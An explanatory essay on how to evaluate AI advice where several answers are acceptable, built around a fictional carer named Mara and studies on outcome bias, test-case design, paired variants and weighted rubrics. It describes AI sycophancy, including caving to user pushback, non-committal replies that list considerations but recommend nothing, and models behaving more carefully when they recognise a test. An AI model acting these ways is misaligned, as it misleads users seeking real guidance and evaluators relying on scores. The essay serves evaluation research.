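# Evaluating AI advice when no single answer is correct

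## What makes advice good when several answers are acceptable

People ask AI systems whether to change jobs, how to look after an ailing parent and what to do with their savings. These questions call for open-ended advice, meaning a recommendation about what to do when several answers are acceptable and the best one depends on the person's situation and values. Asking AI for such advice is now common. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) put the number of people who use standalone AI systems each month above one billion. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of how language models (the systems behind chatbots) respond to everyday dilemmas, describes users turning to them for personal, social and professional advice as well as information.

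Advice with several acceptable answers is harder to evaluate than most of what AI systems produce. A mathematics problem usually has one answer, so a program can mark thousands of replies against a key, but nobody can write a key for a question about an ailing parent. Each test item, or case, is a request for advice with its context. For each case, an evaluator can try to work out the acceptable set, meaning the answers that a competent, informed adviser could defend.

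Mara, a fictional 41-year-old, has a salaried job and £18,000 saved. Her father lives two hours away and has just had a second fall. A sibling lives near him. Mara asks an AI system whether she should quit her job and move in with her father, and gets four replies.

- Answer A: keep the job, take part-time leave and arrange paid care.
- Answer B: move in for a six-month trial on unpaid leave.
- Answer C: a warm reply urging her to quit at once.
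- Answer D: a list of every consideration, with no recommendation.

A and B both belong to the acceptable set. C and D do not, though each has something to say for it.

### Why competent advisers disagree

Some disagreement comes from missing facts. Mara has not said what caused the falls, whether her father wants her in the house, how much her sibling already does, or whether her employer grants unpaid leave. Two advisers who guess differently about these facts will recommend different things, but they might agree after asking Mara a few questions. This is reducible uncertainty, because more information about the case would remove it.

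Even if Mara answers every question, one adviser may give more weight to a daughter's duty and another to her independence, and no further fact about the falls will settle the matter. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on moral argument in language models, defines this kind of conflict formally. It takes dilemmas from four classical works and writes each one as a premise *P* with two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂. It keeps a dilemma only if a logic solver confirms that a person can fulfil either duty but not both, meaning that *P* ∧ *D*₁ and *P* ∧ *D*₂ can each be true but *P* ∧ *D*₁ ∧ *D*₂ cannot. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

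Mara's problem would probably fail the last check. Paid care or a trial period would help both her father and her career to some extent, which is largely why her case has a range of acceptable answers rather than the two in a strict dilemma. The answers differ in how much they help each.

An adviser's values can also influence the choice within that range. *Growth First, Care Second?* gave three language models 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and inferred the models' values from the options they chose. All three consistently ranked exploration and growth above benevolence and connection. The models are not current, and inferring values from choices takes some interpretation. Still, a preference like that could repeatedly push replies to people in Mara's position towards answer A. No single reply would have to be wrong, so an evaluator would notice the pattern only across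 many cases.

Other disagreement arises because some outcomes can't be predicted. Nobody knows whether Mara's father will fall again in the spring, or whether she could find an equivalent job at 42. This uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that it would remain however much she told the adviser.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, sort the hard cases more finely. They call a problem intractable when analytic techniques cannot solve it, and they give seven ways in which this happens:

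- The values at stake are incommensurable, so no single scale measures them all.
- The choice is transformative, meaning that it changes what the chooser wants.
- The uncertainty is radical: nobody can list the outcomes or give them probabilities that are not arbitrary.
- The process is chaotic, so small differences at the start grow into large ones.
- The process is non-stationary, so its probabilities shift before anyone can learn them.
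- The situation lies far outside past experience or available data.
- The best answer would take an infeasible amount of computation.

Several of these fit Mara. Her income and time with her father can't be measured on the same scale, and half a year as a carer may change what she wants from work, so she may look back on the decision with different preferences from those she had when she made it. None of the seven is simply a missing fact that a phone call could supply. This matters for marking because an adviser can ask about a missing fact, but has to recommend something even when the decision is intractable.

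### Where the acceptable set ends

When several answers are acceptable, some can still be better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, Aristotle held that no series of rules, however complicated, can solve every practical problem, but that some acts, including theft and murder, are always wrong. Similarly, the psychologists Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, count tolerance of other people's values as part of wisdom but deny that this implies "full-blown relativity". In an interview for Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Wisdom Profiles*, Staudinger said that because wisdom has no right or wrong answer, we need criteria for telling wiser judgments from less wise ones.

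A rating scale can record both which answer a rater prefers and whether the other is acceptable. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had people rate decisions from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") down to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"). A rating of 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would be reasonable too, and −1 meant that it was incorrect but not unreasonable. A rater who prefers A to B could give A a 1 and B a −1 to show that both are acceptable.

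Answer C should rank much lower. Answer B would get Mara to her father's house just as soon and let her keep her job, so quitting gains her little. Her employer might refuse the leave, so the sound advice is to ask before quitting. This judgment depends on the facts Mara gave. If she had added that her father had only weeks to live, leaving at once would be easy to defend. An evaluator who changes the facts has to work out again which answers are acceptable.

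Answer D is harder to dismiss. It contains no error and could hurt nobody, and one could argue that a machine should leave such a choice to the person. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that systems designed to improve people's lives can become paternalistic when they carry hidden values. But they also distinguish guidance that a person consents to from goals that someone else imposes, and Mara asked what she should do. An assistant can recommend B, say it is assuming she wants to keep her career open, and leave her free to reject that assumption. D falls in what Laukkonen and colleagues call the "not-unsafe" region, where a system avoids every known failure without being reliably good for anyone.

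### Practical wisdom

The definition of the acceptable set depends on the idea of a competent adviser but gives no way to recognise one. Aristotle raised the same difficulty at the start of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he observed that someone who knows only that the right medicines are the ones a skilled doctor would prescribe still doesn't know which to take. Much of the rest of the book is about *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation, including which considerations matter and how much.

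Aristotle says this ability is not a science, because science concerns things that cannot be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about those. It also requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. The advice that "carers should look after themselves too" is similarly general, whereas Mara needs to know whether six months without pay is safe on £18,000.

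Some of Aristotle's distinctions apply to marking advice. He says a person can arrive at the right action through a false premise, but that this is not good deliberation. A reply that recommended answer B because £18,000 would last Mara ten years would have the right conclusion and deserve a poor mark. He also separates practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at achieving any goal, good or bad. Answer C may be a very clever way to make Mara feel supported. If that is what she hoped to hear, it is also sycophantic, because it pleases her at the expense of sound advice. Finally, he says practical wisdom "issues commands", while a related capacity, understanding, "only judges". Answer D shows understanding at best, but understanding is the virtue an evaluator needs, since Aristotle describes it as judging soundly what someone else says about practical matters.

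He adds that nobody can be practically wise without being good. People dispute whether an AI system could meet that condition, but an evaluator can score the judgment shown in a reply without deciding whether the adviser is good.

Psychologists began to study wisdom empirically in the 1980s. Baltes and Staudinger define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. Their five criteria are rich factual knowledge about life, rich procedural knowledge (how to weigh goals, handle conflicts and give advice), attention to the many contexts and stages of a life, tolerance of differing values, and the ability to recognize and manage uncertainty. Trained judges score spoken responses to life problems against these criteria.

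Their results complicate Aristotle's claim that the young cannot be practically wise because they lack experience. Across four studies of 533 people aged 20 to 89, wisdom scores stayed flat from about 25 to 75. Clinical psychologists scored higher than people of similar age and education in other professions, though they still averaged only 3.8 on a seven-point scale. The right kind of experience therefore seems to help, even though age alone does not. A high intelligence score is also limited evidence of good judgment about life, at least in people. In a study with 33 measures of intelligence, thinking style and personality, no single measure accounted for more than 18% of the variation in wisdom scores, and intelligence explained only 2% beyond what the other measures did.

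Most theories of wisdom include awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, attention to other perspectives and some balancing of interests, but they differ on emotion. *Wisdom*, an encyclopedia entry (Grossmann, 2024), lists as unresolved whether empathy is part of wisdom or separate from it. This directly affects scores, because raters who treat warmth as part of wisdom will find something to reward in answer C, but the five Berlin criteria do not include warmth.

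Johnson and colleagues focus on how a wise person chooses among ways of thinking, rather than on what that person knows. People handle intractable problems with simple strategies, such as the rule of thumb "put family first". Mara could equally apply "never give up a salary without another one lined up", which conflicts with the first rule. She has to decide which rule fits, gather the facts needed to apply it and notice when it gives an absurd result. Johnson and colleagues call this metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and they name six processes that wise people commonly use.

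| Process | What it involves | What an adviser to Mara might do |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing what one does and does not know | Admit that the cause of the falls is unclear |
| Epistemic deference | Yielding to others' expertise where appropriate | Suggest a medical assessment before any move |
| Scenario flexibility | Considering how events might unfold | Plan for a third fall and for a recovery |
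| Context adaptability | Seeing how a situation resembles or differs from others | Notice that a sibling nearby changes the usual advice |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several points of view | Ask what the father and the sibling want |
| Viewpoint balancing | Integrating interests that conflict | Fit the father's safety and Mara's income into one plan |

The descriptions follow Johnson and colleagues, but the advice to Mara is illustrative. They argue from the psychology of human wisdom and do not test whether advice with these features serves people better. They say wisdom is hard to measure with ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because a test item needs enough detail to resemble a real situation and the scoring has to cover the reasoning as well as the result.

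### Good decisions and good results

Decision analysts judge a choice by what the chooser knew and could expect at the time, rather than by how it turned out, because chance also affects the outcome. Most people find this hard to do. If Mara follows answer C and a better job near her father happens to come up a month later, C was still bad advice. Answer B would still be acceptable even if she followed it and he fell again in the first week.

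Baron and Hershey measured how much outcomes affect people's judgments of decisions. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 to −3. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome added 0.70 points. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

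Later experiments ruled out other explanations. One used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so that hidden medical information could not explain the bias. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Another experiment found the bias in predictions of a physician's future competence, even though someone else performed the procedures. In the last experiment, 111 students each saw only one result of another student's choices between two decks of cards. In one version, the student drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one, which makes sense after a loss but less sense after a win. Of the 29 who saw wins, 13 became more willing to let that student decide for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw losses, three became more willing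 and 12 less.

The earlier samples were small, but the effect has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online and showed each of them only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. The study used a single scenario, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other decisions. Only 44 participants thought the outcome should not count, and they showed the bias too (0.64 standard deviations). Most of the others thought it should count. Evaluators who recruit raters from the general public therefore cannot assume that the raters think a decision should be judged separately from its result, or that they will judge it that way.

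Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which it is reasonable to treat results as evidence about a decision. In the first, the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, so a bad result suggests a bad decision. This seldom applies to AI advice, because the evaluator can usually read the whole request and the whole reply. In the second, many similar decisions have been made, and their results show how likely each outcome is. An evaluator can learn almost nothing about answer B from one failed trial period, but if hundreds of people in Mara's position took unpaid leave and most of them lost their jobs, competent advisers would have to stop recommending it.

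### What a score has to do

Outcome bias also shows that ratings can be consistent and wrong. If every rater knows that Mara's father fell again, they may all mark answer B down by the same amount. Their scores would then be reliable but not valid. Reliability is the extent to which the same answer gets the same score from another rater or on another day. Agreement, the extent to which independent raters give the same answer the same verdict, is one form of reliability. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its users say it measures, which here is the quality of judgment. Scoring answers by word count would be perfectly reliable and would probably put answer D first every time, but it wouldn't measure judgment.

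Popular wisdom questionnaires ask people to rate themselves. Grossmann reports that critics doubt the validity of these questionnaires because respondents may give the answers that look good. Consistency in language models can be similarly misleading. The subtitle of *Consistency Is Not Validity* describes models that became "decisive but pliable" after training on moral arguments that the models themselves had rewarded.

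One way to check validity is to compare a score with behaviour it should predict. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' results on tests of moral attitudes with the advice they give on moral dilemmas. One language model read the advice of 13 others and judged whether each piece favoured a particular action. Two authors then labelled 100 of the answers by hand. When their labels differed from the model's, it was typically because the answer was ambiguous, so replies like D are hard to measure as well as unhelpful.

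Evaluators of open-ended advice have four main methods. With a rubric, they mark each answer against a list of criteria, usually weighted. On an expert panel, several qualified people judge the same answers independently. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same case and picks the better one, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. An outcome study tracks what happens to people after they receive advice, ideally with random assignment. Evaluators could score Mara's four replies with a rubric in an afternoon, but they would have to wait until the end of the six months for the results of an outcome study of answer B.

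## Choosing the questions and the context to include

All four methods need test cases, and the choice of cases can determine the result. A system that advises well on pensions may advise badly on a family quarrel, so a test made mostly of pension questions would overstate how well it advises in general.

Evaluators can sensibly start with the questions people actually ask. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of one million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of the conversations left after filtering for unique users, or 6%, someone asked what to do in their own life. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. These shares are a rough guide, because Claude's users do not represent the public and a language model sorted the conversations.

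Mara's question is about health, work, family and money at once. Anthropic's researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, which hides such mixtures. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) found that a quarter of 972 conversations in which people sought legal guidance covered more than one area of law. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

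A test that copies the real proportions of questions may include too few high-stakes cases. In Anthropic's proportions, a test of 100 cases would have fewer than 25 on parenting, law, ethics, spirituality and personal development combined, yet the researchers found people asking about infant care and immigration. An evaluator who worries about serious harm should include extra high-stakes cases and report their scores separately.

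### Where cases come from

Real requests for advice are the obvious source of questions. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) uses 282 questions that patients and relatives had put to the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, an American charity whose staff first removed identifying details. One family asked how to decide whether a relative should stop treatment and focus on quality of life. By contrast, the researchers found only one case directly about pancreatic cancer in HealthBench, a broad health benchmark that they describe as relying on questions from language models.

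Real questions are not always open-ended, though. Another question in PanCanBench asks whether a vegan diet stalls the cancer, which an adviser can answer from the evidence. The set is also small, covers one disease, and includes only questions from people who had found the helpline and chosen to use it.

Chat logs have similar selection problems. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. The donors were crowdworkers willing to share private chats, and those in India and Pakistan were disproportionately young and male. Who donates affects which questions appear. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's, so a mostly male sample could include very few people in a position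 like Mara's.

People also choose which conversations to publish. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) sorted 16,447 opening requests for advice by phrasing. Long messages with little usable information made up 16% of the requests from WildChat but only 2–7% of those from ShareChat, a collection of chats that users shared.

Evaluators can collect many questions from online forums. For *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) took 600 from a Stack Exchange site about interpersonal problems, but they warn that an English-language forum may reflect Western assumptions. Forum users may also explain more than they would to a chatbot because they are writing for strangers.

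Experts can write cases that rarely appear in logs, and they can control every detail. But experts know which facts matter and include them, when working that out is part of the adviser's job. Baek and colleagues argue that well-known hand-made benchmarks consist mostly of clear, specific requests and miss the rambling ones.

Language models can easily generate thousands of dilemmas, but these may reflect the model's stereotypes about people's problems. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected 2,700 Reddit posts for *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model turn them into plain questions about health and money, and chose the final set by hand. They acknowledge that the model may still have introduced its own biases. For most purposes, it seems better to start from real requests and use experts or models to vary them.

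### How much context to supply

Mara could ask only, "Should I quit my job and move in with my dad?" or she could also give her age, her savings, her father's two falls and the fact that a sibling lives nearby. The short version tests whether a system asks for missing information, while the detailed version tests how it weighs the information it is given. A system may be good at only one of these, so the two versions need separate scores.

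Baek and colleagues found that assistants in the logs asked clarifying questions in only 7–12% of replies, depending on the style of the request. They asked most often when requests were short, vague and in the first person. Long messages with little information prompted clarifying questions hardly more often than ordinary requests did, and only 19% of them got a direct answer, compared with 67% of ordinary requests. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and long, uninformative messages made up only 3% of requests about personal decisions. Still, a test with only tidy questions would never detect assistants' trouble with such messages.

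The format of a test can also discourage systems from asking questions. If the conversation ends after one reply, a system that asks Mara three good questions has not recommended anything, and a marker may treat its reply like answer D. The evaluator can easily fix this by allowing another turn and supplying the missing facts, or by telling systems that they may give a provisional recommendation along with their questions.

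*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to the second arrangement, an assistant that asked questions in one column and showed its best answer so far in another. In a blinded study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this assistant and an ordinary one, in random order. They rated the assistant that asked for context as more helpful and more relevant to their situation. The ordinary assistant had a single column, so the layout may explain part of the difference, and the ratings measured satisfaction rather than health. But in the team's earlier interviews, people valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns.

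The evaluator must also decide how much information about the user to give the judge. Kempermann and colleagues had a language model score the safety of replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale. It scored each reply once for a generic user and once for a particular person, whose profile came from professionals in health or finance. For highly vulnerable people, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

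The researchers then added up to five facts about the person to the question. This raised the informed score for the most vulnerable group to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained. It made no significant difference whether they chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. The researchers did not check the judge's scores against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

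Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same scale to real conversations, taking context only from what each person had told ChatGPT in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were rated high-risk once the judge saw this history. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, since an exercise plan that suits a healthy adult can injure someone recovering from surgery. This analysis covered the 5,657 conversations with a usable history, which were already riskier than average.

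Scoring this way can penalise an adviser for not using a fact it didn't have. If Mara never mentions her savings and turns out to have £1,500, answer B could ruin her. A judge who marks B down for that comes close to the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. The lower score fairly measures the risk to Mara, but it fairly measures the adviser's judgment only if the adviser knew about her savings or should have asked. An evaluator can score the risk and the judgment separately.

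### Cases with more than one turn

Many requests for advice come after the first message. Mohseni and Spanakis found that in 31% of conversations containing a request for legal guidance, the user first asked for it after the opening turn, though they did not check this figure by hand. The median conversation had only two user turns, so even two-turn test cases would cover much of what single-turn cases miss.

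Later turns can also change the advice. Anthropic's researchers found sycophantic replies in 18% of the guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. A system might recommend answer B to Mara, then switch to answer C when she says that a good daughter would quit. A single-turn test would miss the switch because it would record only the sound first reply.

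Either a fixed script or a language model can play the user in these cases. With a fixed script, Mara's later messages stay the same whatever the system replies, so every system faces the same test, but she cannot answer unexpected questions. A language model can play Mara from a fact sheet, with rules about what she volunteers and what she reveals only if asked. She might mention the falls at once but admit only when asked that her father doesn't want her in the house.

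Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did. AI agents also succeeded more often with them. The tasks did not involve personal advice, but the same weakness would matter here, because a simulated Mara who patiently answers ten questions would make a system that asks too many look better than it is.

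Swapping one simulator for another may not help much. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that most of the 24 simulators it covered in coding and writing tasks behaved like one another and unlike real users. Combining simulators with complementary behaviours brought them closer to real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) recommends comparing whole sets of real and simulated conversations, because a judge who reads them one at a time can find each plausible but miss that the simulated set is too uniform.

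Anthropic's researchers had newer models continue real conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which older Claude models had been sycophantic. This tests whether a model can correct course after earlier sycophancy, but doesn't measure how often it would be sycophantic in a new conversation.

### Changing one fact at a time

A single case shows little about why a system recommended what it did. Paired variants, which are versions of a case that differ in one respect, help because a consistent difference in the advice must come from that change. For Mara, the procedure could go as follows.

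1. Write the base case, with savings of £18,000, and work out its acceptable set (A and B).
2. Change a fact that should matter, and write down the expected effect before seeing any replies. If Mara needs £1,500 a month, six months of unpaid leave costs £9,000. She can afford that with £18,000, but savings of £1,500 would last one month. B should drop out unless the reply finds another source of money.
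3. Go back to the base case and change something that should not matter. Mara becomes Mark, or "Should I quit my job?" becomes "Is it time for me to leave work?"
4. Put each version to the system several times, in a new conversation each time, and record which action it recommends.
5. Compare the differences between versions with the differences between repeats of the same version.

Suppose that three systems answer each version ten times. These invented figures show how often each recommends B.

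| System | Base case | Savings of £1,500 | Name changed to Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 7 | 1 | 1 |

System X responds appropriately to both changes. It recommends B six fewer times when Mara's savings are removed and one fewer time when the name is changed, and a difference of one in ten could easily be chance. Y is perfectly consistent, but its recommendations don't change when the savings are removed. Z's recommendations change with the savings, but they also differ between a son and a daughter. An evaluator who changed only the name would rank Y first, and would rank a system that always answered D just as high.

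*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, applies this idea on a large scale. The researchers asked GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares for each of the same 1,000 fictional investors, and repeated each case five times per model. They decided beforehand which attributes ought to matter (such as risk tolerance and time horizon), which might matter (such as age and marital status) and which should not (gender and ethnicity).

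Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the largest effects on all three models. Depending on the model, 83–92% of investors got the same recommendation all five times. Gender had no detectable effect on GPT or Gemini, but the odds that Claude would choose a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times as high for women as for otherwise identical men. Gemini gave non-White investors slightly more cautious portfolios. The investor's goal should affect the advice, but the models responded to it differently. When the goal was to pay for education rather than retirement, GPT and Gemini became more cautious and Claude became less cautious. An evaluator therefore has to justify both why a fact should change the advice and in which direction.

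*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a smaller study at the University of Georgia that gave seven chatbots three money scenarios, varying only the person's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 every time. Meta AI steered women towards safer investments, the opposite of what the Bond researchers found for Claude, so a result for one system may not hold for another. All seven chatbots recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year, regardless of the person's race or gender. Agreement may be more likely where a well-known rule of thumb exists.

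In real use, wording and facts vary together. MIT Sloan (2026) reported that prompts written by men tended to produce more aggressive investment advice than prompts written by women. This finding is useful, but only paired variants can separate the effect of phrasing from the effect of the facts people chose to include.

### When a difference is tailoring and when it is bias

Good advice sometimes differs between groups. If Mara writes that children in her family care for their parents at home, an adviser should give that weight, which strengthens the case for B. If she lives in another country, her leave entitlement and the cost of care will differ, and the recommendation may have to change. Both details are relevant to the decision. But if the system changes its advice based only on her name or language, it is guessing her values from her group.

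Such a guess can sound reasonable. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the Georgia researchers, suggested that a chatbot might assume a minority man would take longer to find a new job and so need more savings. Even if that is true on average, it may be false of the man who is asking. An evaluator can test this explanation by giving the chatbot the missing fact, for example that both men could find equivalent work within a month. If the gap remains, job prospects do not explain it.

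The effect of language is harder to judge. Won and Hu had eight models choose among confronting someone, disengaging, and redirecting the situation, for instance through mediation or compromise. The models chose confrontation 34% of the time when the questions were in the original English, 29% when the questions were translated into 12 other languages, and 32% when the models answered in English but in the role of a native speaker of one of those languages. The main patterns held when the researchers kept only the closest translations.

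Won and Hu do not call either version culturally correct, because they did not compare the advice with what real speakers would say. An evaluator could ask competent advisers from each community to define the set of acceptable answers for the case. Even then, "a native Korean speaker" covers people of every age, class and region, and a person may have left home to escape the local norm.

A system can be biased between groups even when every answer it gives is acceptable, as with the models' preference for growth over connection. If a system usually gives answer B to daughters and answer A to sons, women will lose more income than men.

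### Leaked cases and recognisable tests

Evaluation material can leak into a model's training data even when the questions have no single correct answer. Developers may have trained their models on the same forum posts that evaluators use, along with the replies. A model could then repeat the most popular reply without weighing the considerations involved. Marking criteria can leak too. Zhao and colleagues published theirs online, which lets other researchers check them but also lets developers train on them.

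To reduce the chance that a model has already seen the cases, evaluators can keep some private and write new ones after its training data ends. They can also change a detail in a well-known case. Suppose a published post describes a woman with £18,000, and the evaluator changes the sum to £1,500. If the model still gives the advice that suited the original, it may be relying on memory, or it may be bad at weighing money. Making the same change to an unpublished case can help distinguish these explanations.

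A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the case. For example, a prompt that lists nine attributes of a user and three portfolios to choose from may reveal the test, because few people write that way. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its score will overstate the quality of the advice users get. Cases that keep the typos and digressions of real messages should be harder to recognise as tests. To check, the evaluator can mix test cases with real requests and see whether a language model can tell them apart.

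Comparing test results with real conversations can also reveal changes that curated tests might miss. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries studied. They could not establish why, but suggest that newer models may refuse less often or sustain longer conversations.

### How many cases a test needs

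Performance varies from case to case, so a score from a few cases depends heavily on which ones the evaluator picked. Adding cases reduces this error, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 across cases, the 95% margin of error on the average is about ±8 points with 25 cases, ±4 with 100 and ±2 with 400.

Repeating the same cases helps much less. Let σ² be the total variance of the scores, ρ the share of it that comes from differences between cases, *n* the number of cases and *r* the number of repeats. The variance of the average score is then

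σ² [ρ/*n* + (1 − ρ)/(*nr*)].

In the Bond study, ρ was at least 0.92 for the portfolios each model chose. With ρ at 0.92, asking each of 100 cases five times narrows the margin of error by only about 3% compared with asking each once. Using the same 500 replies for 500 different cases narrows it by 55%. Scores for free-text advice probably vary more between repeats than choices among three portfolios do, so repeats would help somewhat more there.

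Rare faults take the most cases to detect. If changing Mara's name to Mark, and making similar changes in 59 other cases, never alters the advice, such changes could still alter it up to about 5% of the time, because the upper 95% limit after *n* pairs with no change is roughly 3/*n*. Small effects are just as hard to detect. The Bond researchers found an ethnicity effect in Gemini with 5,000 replies, but a separate run with one reply per investor, at the model's least random setting, did not confirm it. The 5,000 replies also covered only 1,000 investors, and the test for each model counted near-identical repeats as separate observations, so the evidence for the effect is weaker than 5,000 independent replies would provide.

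## Writing a rubric and scoring with it

Once the cases are ready, an evaluator using a rubric has to decide what a good reply to each one would contain. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, call rubrics the leading way to assess language models in medicine. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example. 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 health conversations. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, compare HealthBench with their own Chinese benchmark and report a median of 11 criteria per HealthBench conversation.

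### Criteria, weights and the formula

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to law and finance. For it, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 per task. Each criterion had to be correct, test exactly one thing, contain all the information needed to apply it, and be clear enough for most readers to agree on whether a reply met it. Together, a task's criteria had to cover everything in a perfect reply without counting anything twice.

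The professionals then chose one of six levels of importance for each criterion and picked a weight within that level. Weights of 8 to 10 are for things the reply fails without, 4 to 7 for things that substantially strengthen it, and 1 to 3 for optional extras. Negative weights mirror these, down to −10 for errors that make a reply harmful or invalid. Independent experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. That is good evidence for the individual criteria, but the experts did not check whether the total scores rank replies correctly.

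A grader, who may be a person or a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of criterion *i*, let *mᵢ* be 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, and let *P* be the sum of the positive weights alone. HealthBench and PRBench both score a reply as

*s* = (Σ *wᵢmᵢ*) / *P*.

A reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and a reply with more penalties than credits scores below 0. Negative scores stay negative when the evaluator averages across *n* cases. Only the final average has a floor:

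*S* = max(0, (*s*₁ + … + *sₙ*)/*n*).

One harmful reply can therefore cancel the credit from a good reply to another case. Because the average is floored at zero, a published zero may also hide a negative average. In OpenAI's published results for its GPT-5 generation of models, the older GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench. On a subset of hard cases, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and GPT-5 with extended thinking scored 46.2%.

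Akyürek and colleagues also propose a version of the score that can't go below zero. If *N* is the total size of the negative weights, the score becomes (Σ *wᵢmᵢ* + *N*)/(*P* + *N*). This makes cases with different penalties easier to compare, but replies earn credit for avoiding errors, so even a blank reply scores above zero. With the ordinary formula, the best models of November 2025 scored 0.51 on PRBench's finance tasks and 0.50 on its legal tasks, but only 0.39 and 0.37 on the hardest subsets. Developers have since released much stronger models.

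### Scoring Mara's four replies

A short rubric for Mara might have four positive criteria, worth 26 points in total, and one negative criterion. Suppose answer A leaves out the sibling, answer B doesn't discuss the money, and answer D, which lists every consideration, includes a trial period among the options.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the father's wishes and needs | +8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
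| Checks how long savings last | +6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Offers a reversible step | +7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Considers the sibling's share | +5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Endorses quitting at once without conditions | −9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Total | | 21 | 20 | −1 | 26 |
| Score (total ÷ 26) | | 0.81 | 0.77 | −0.04 | 1.00 |

The rubric correctly ranks C last and reveals a real gap in B, which recommends six months without pay but doesn't address whether Mara can afford it. But D gets a perfect score even though it recommends nothing.

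Some of the criteria could be better. "Considers the father's wishes and needs" tests two things, so C gets all 8 points for discussing the danger of another fall, even if it doesn't address whether he wants his daughter in the house. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists this kind of bundling as a common fault, along with criteria that require a grader to verify something without supplying the facts. "Checks how long savings last" has the second fault, because a reply could meet it with a badly wrong calculation. The criterion should state that the savings last a year at £1,500 a month.

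Better wording would not stop D from winning, though. Each positive criterion gives points for including something, and nothing in the rubric penalises including too much, so a reply that mentions everything correctly must get the maximum. Weighting the father's needs above the sibling's share doesn't help either, because D earns both sets of points without having to know which matters more. It can give the sibling three paragraphs and the falls one line. D also avoids the risk of committing to a recommendation, even though Mara asked for one.

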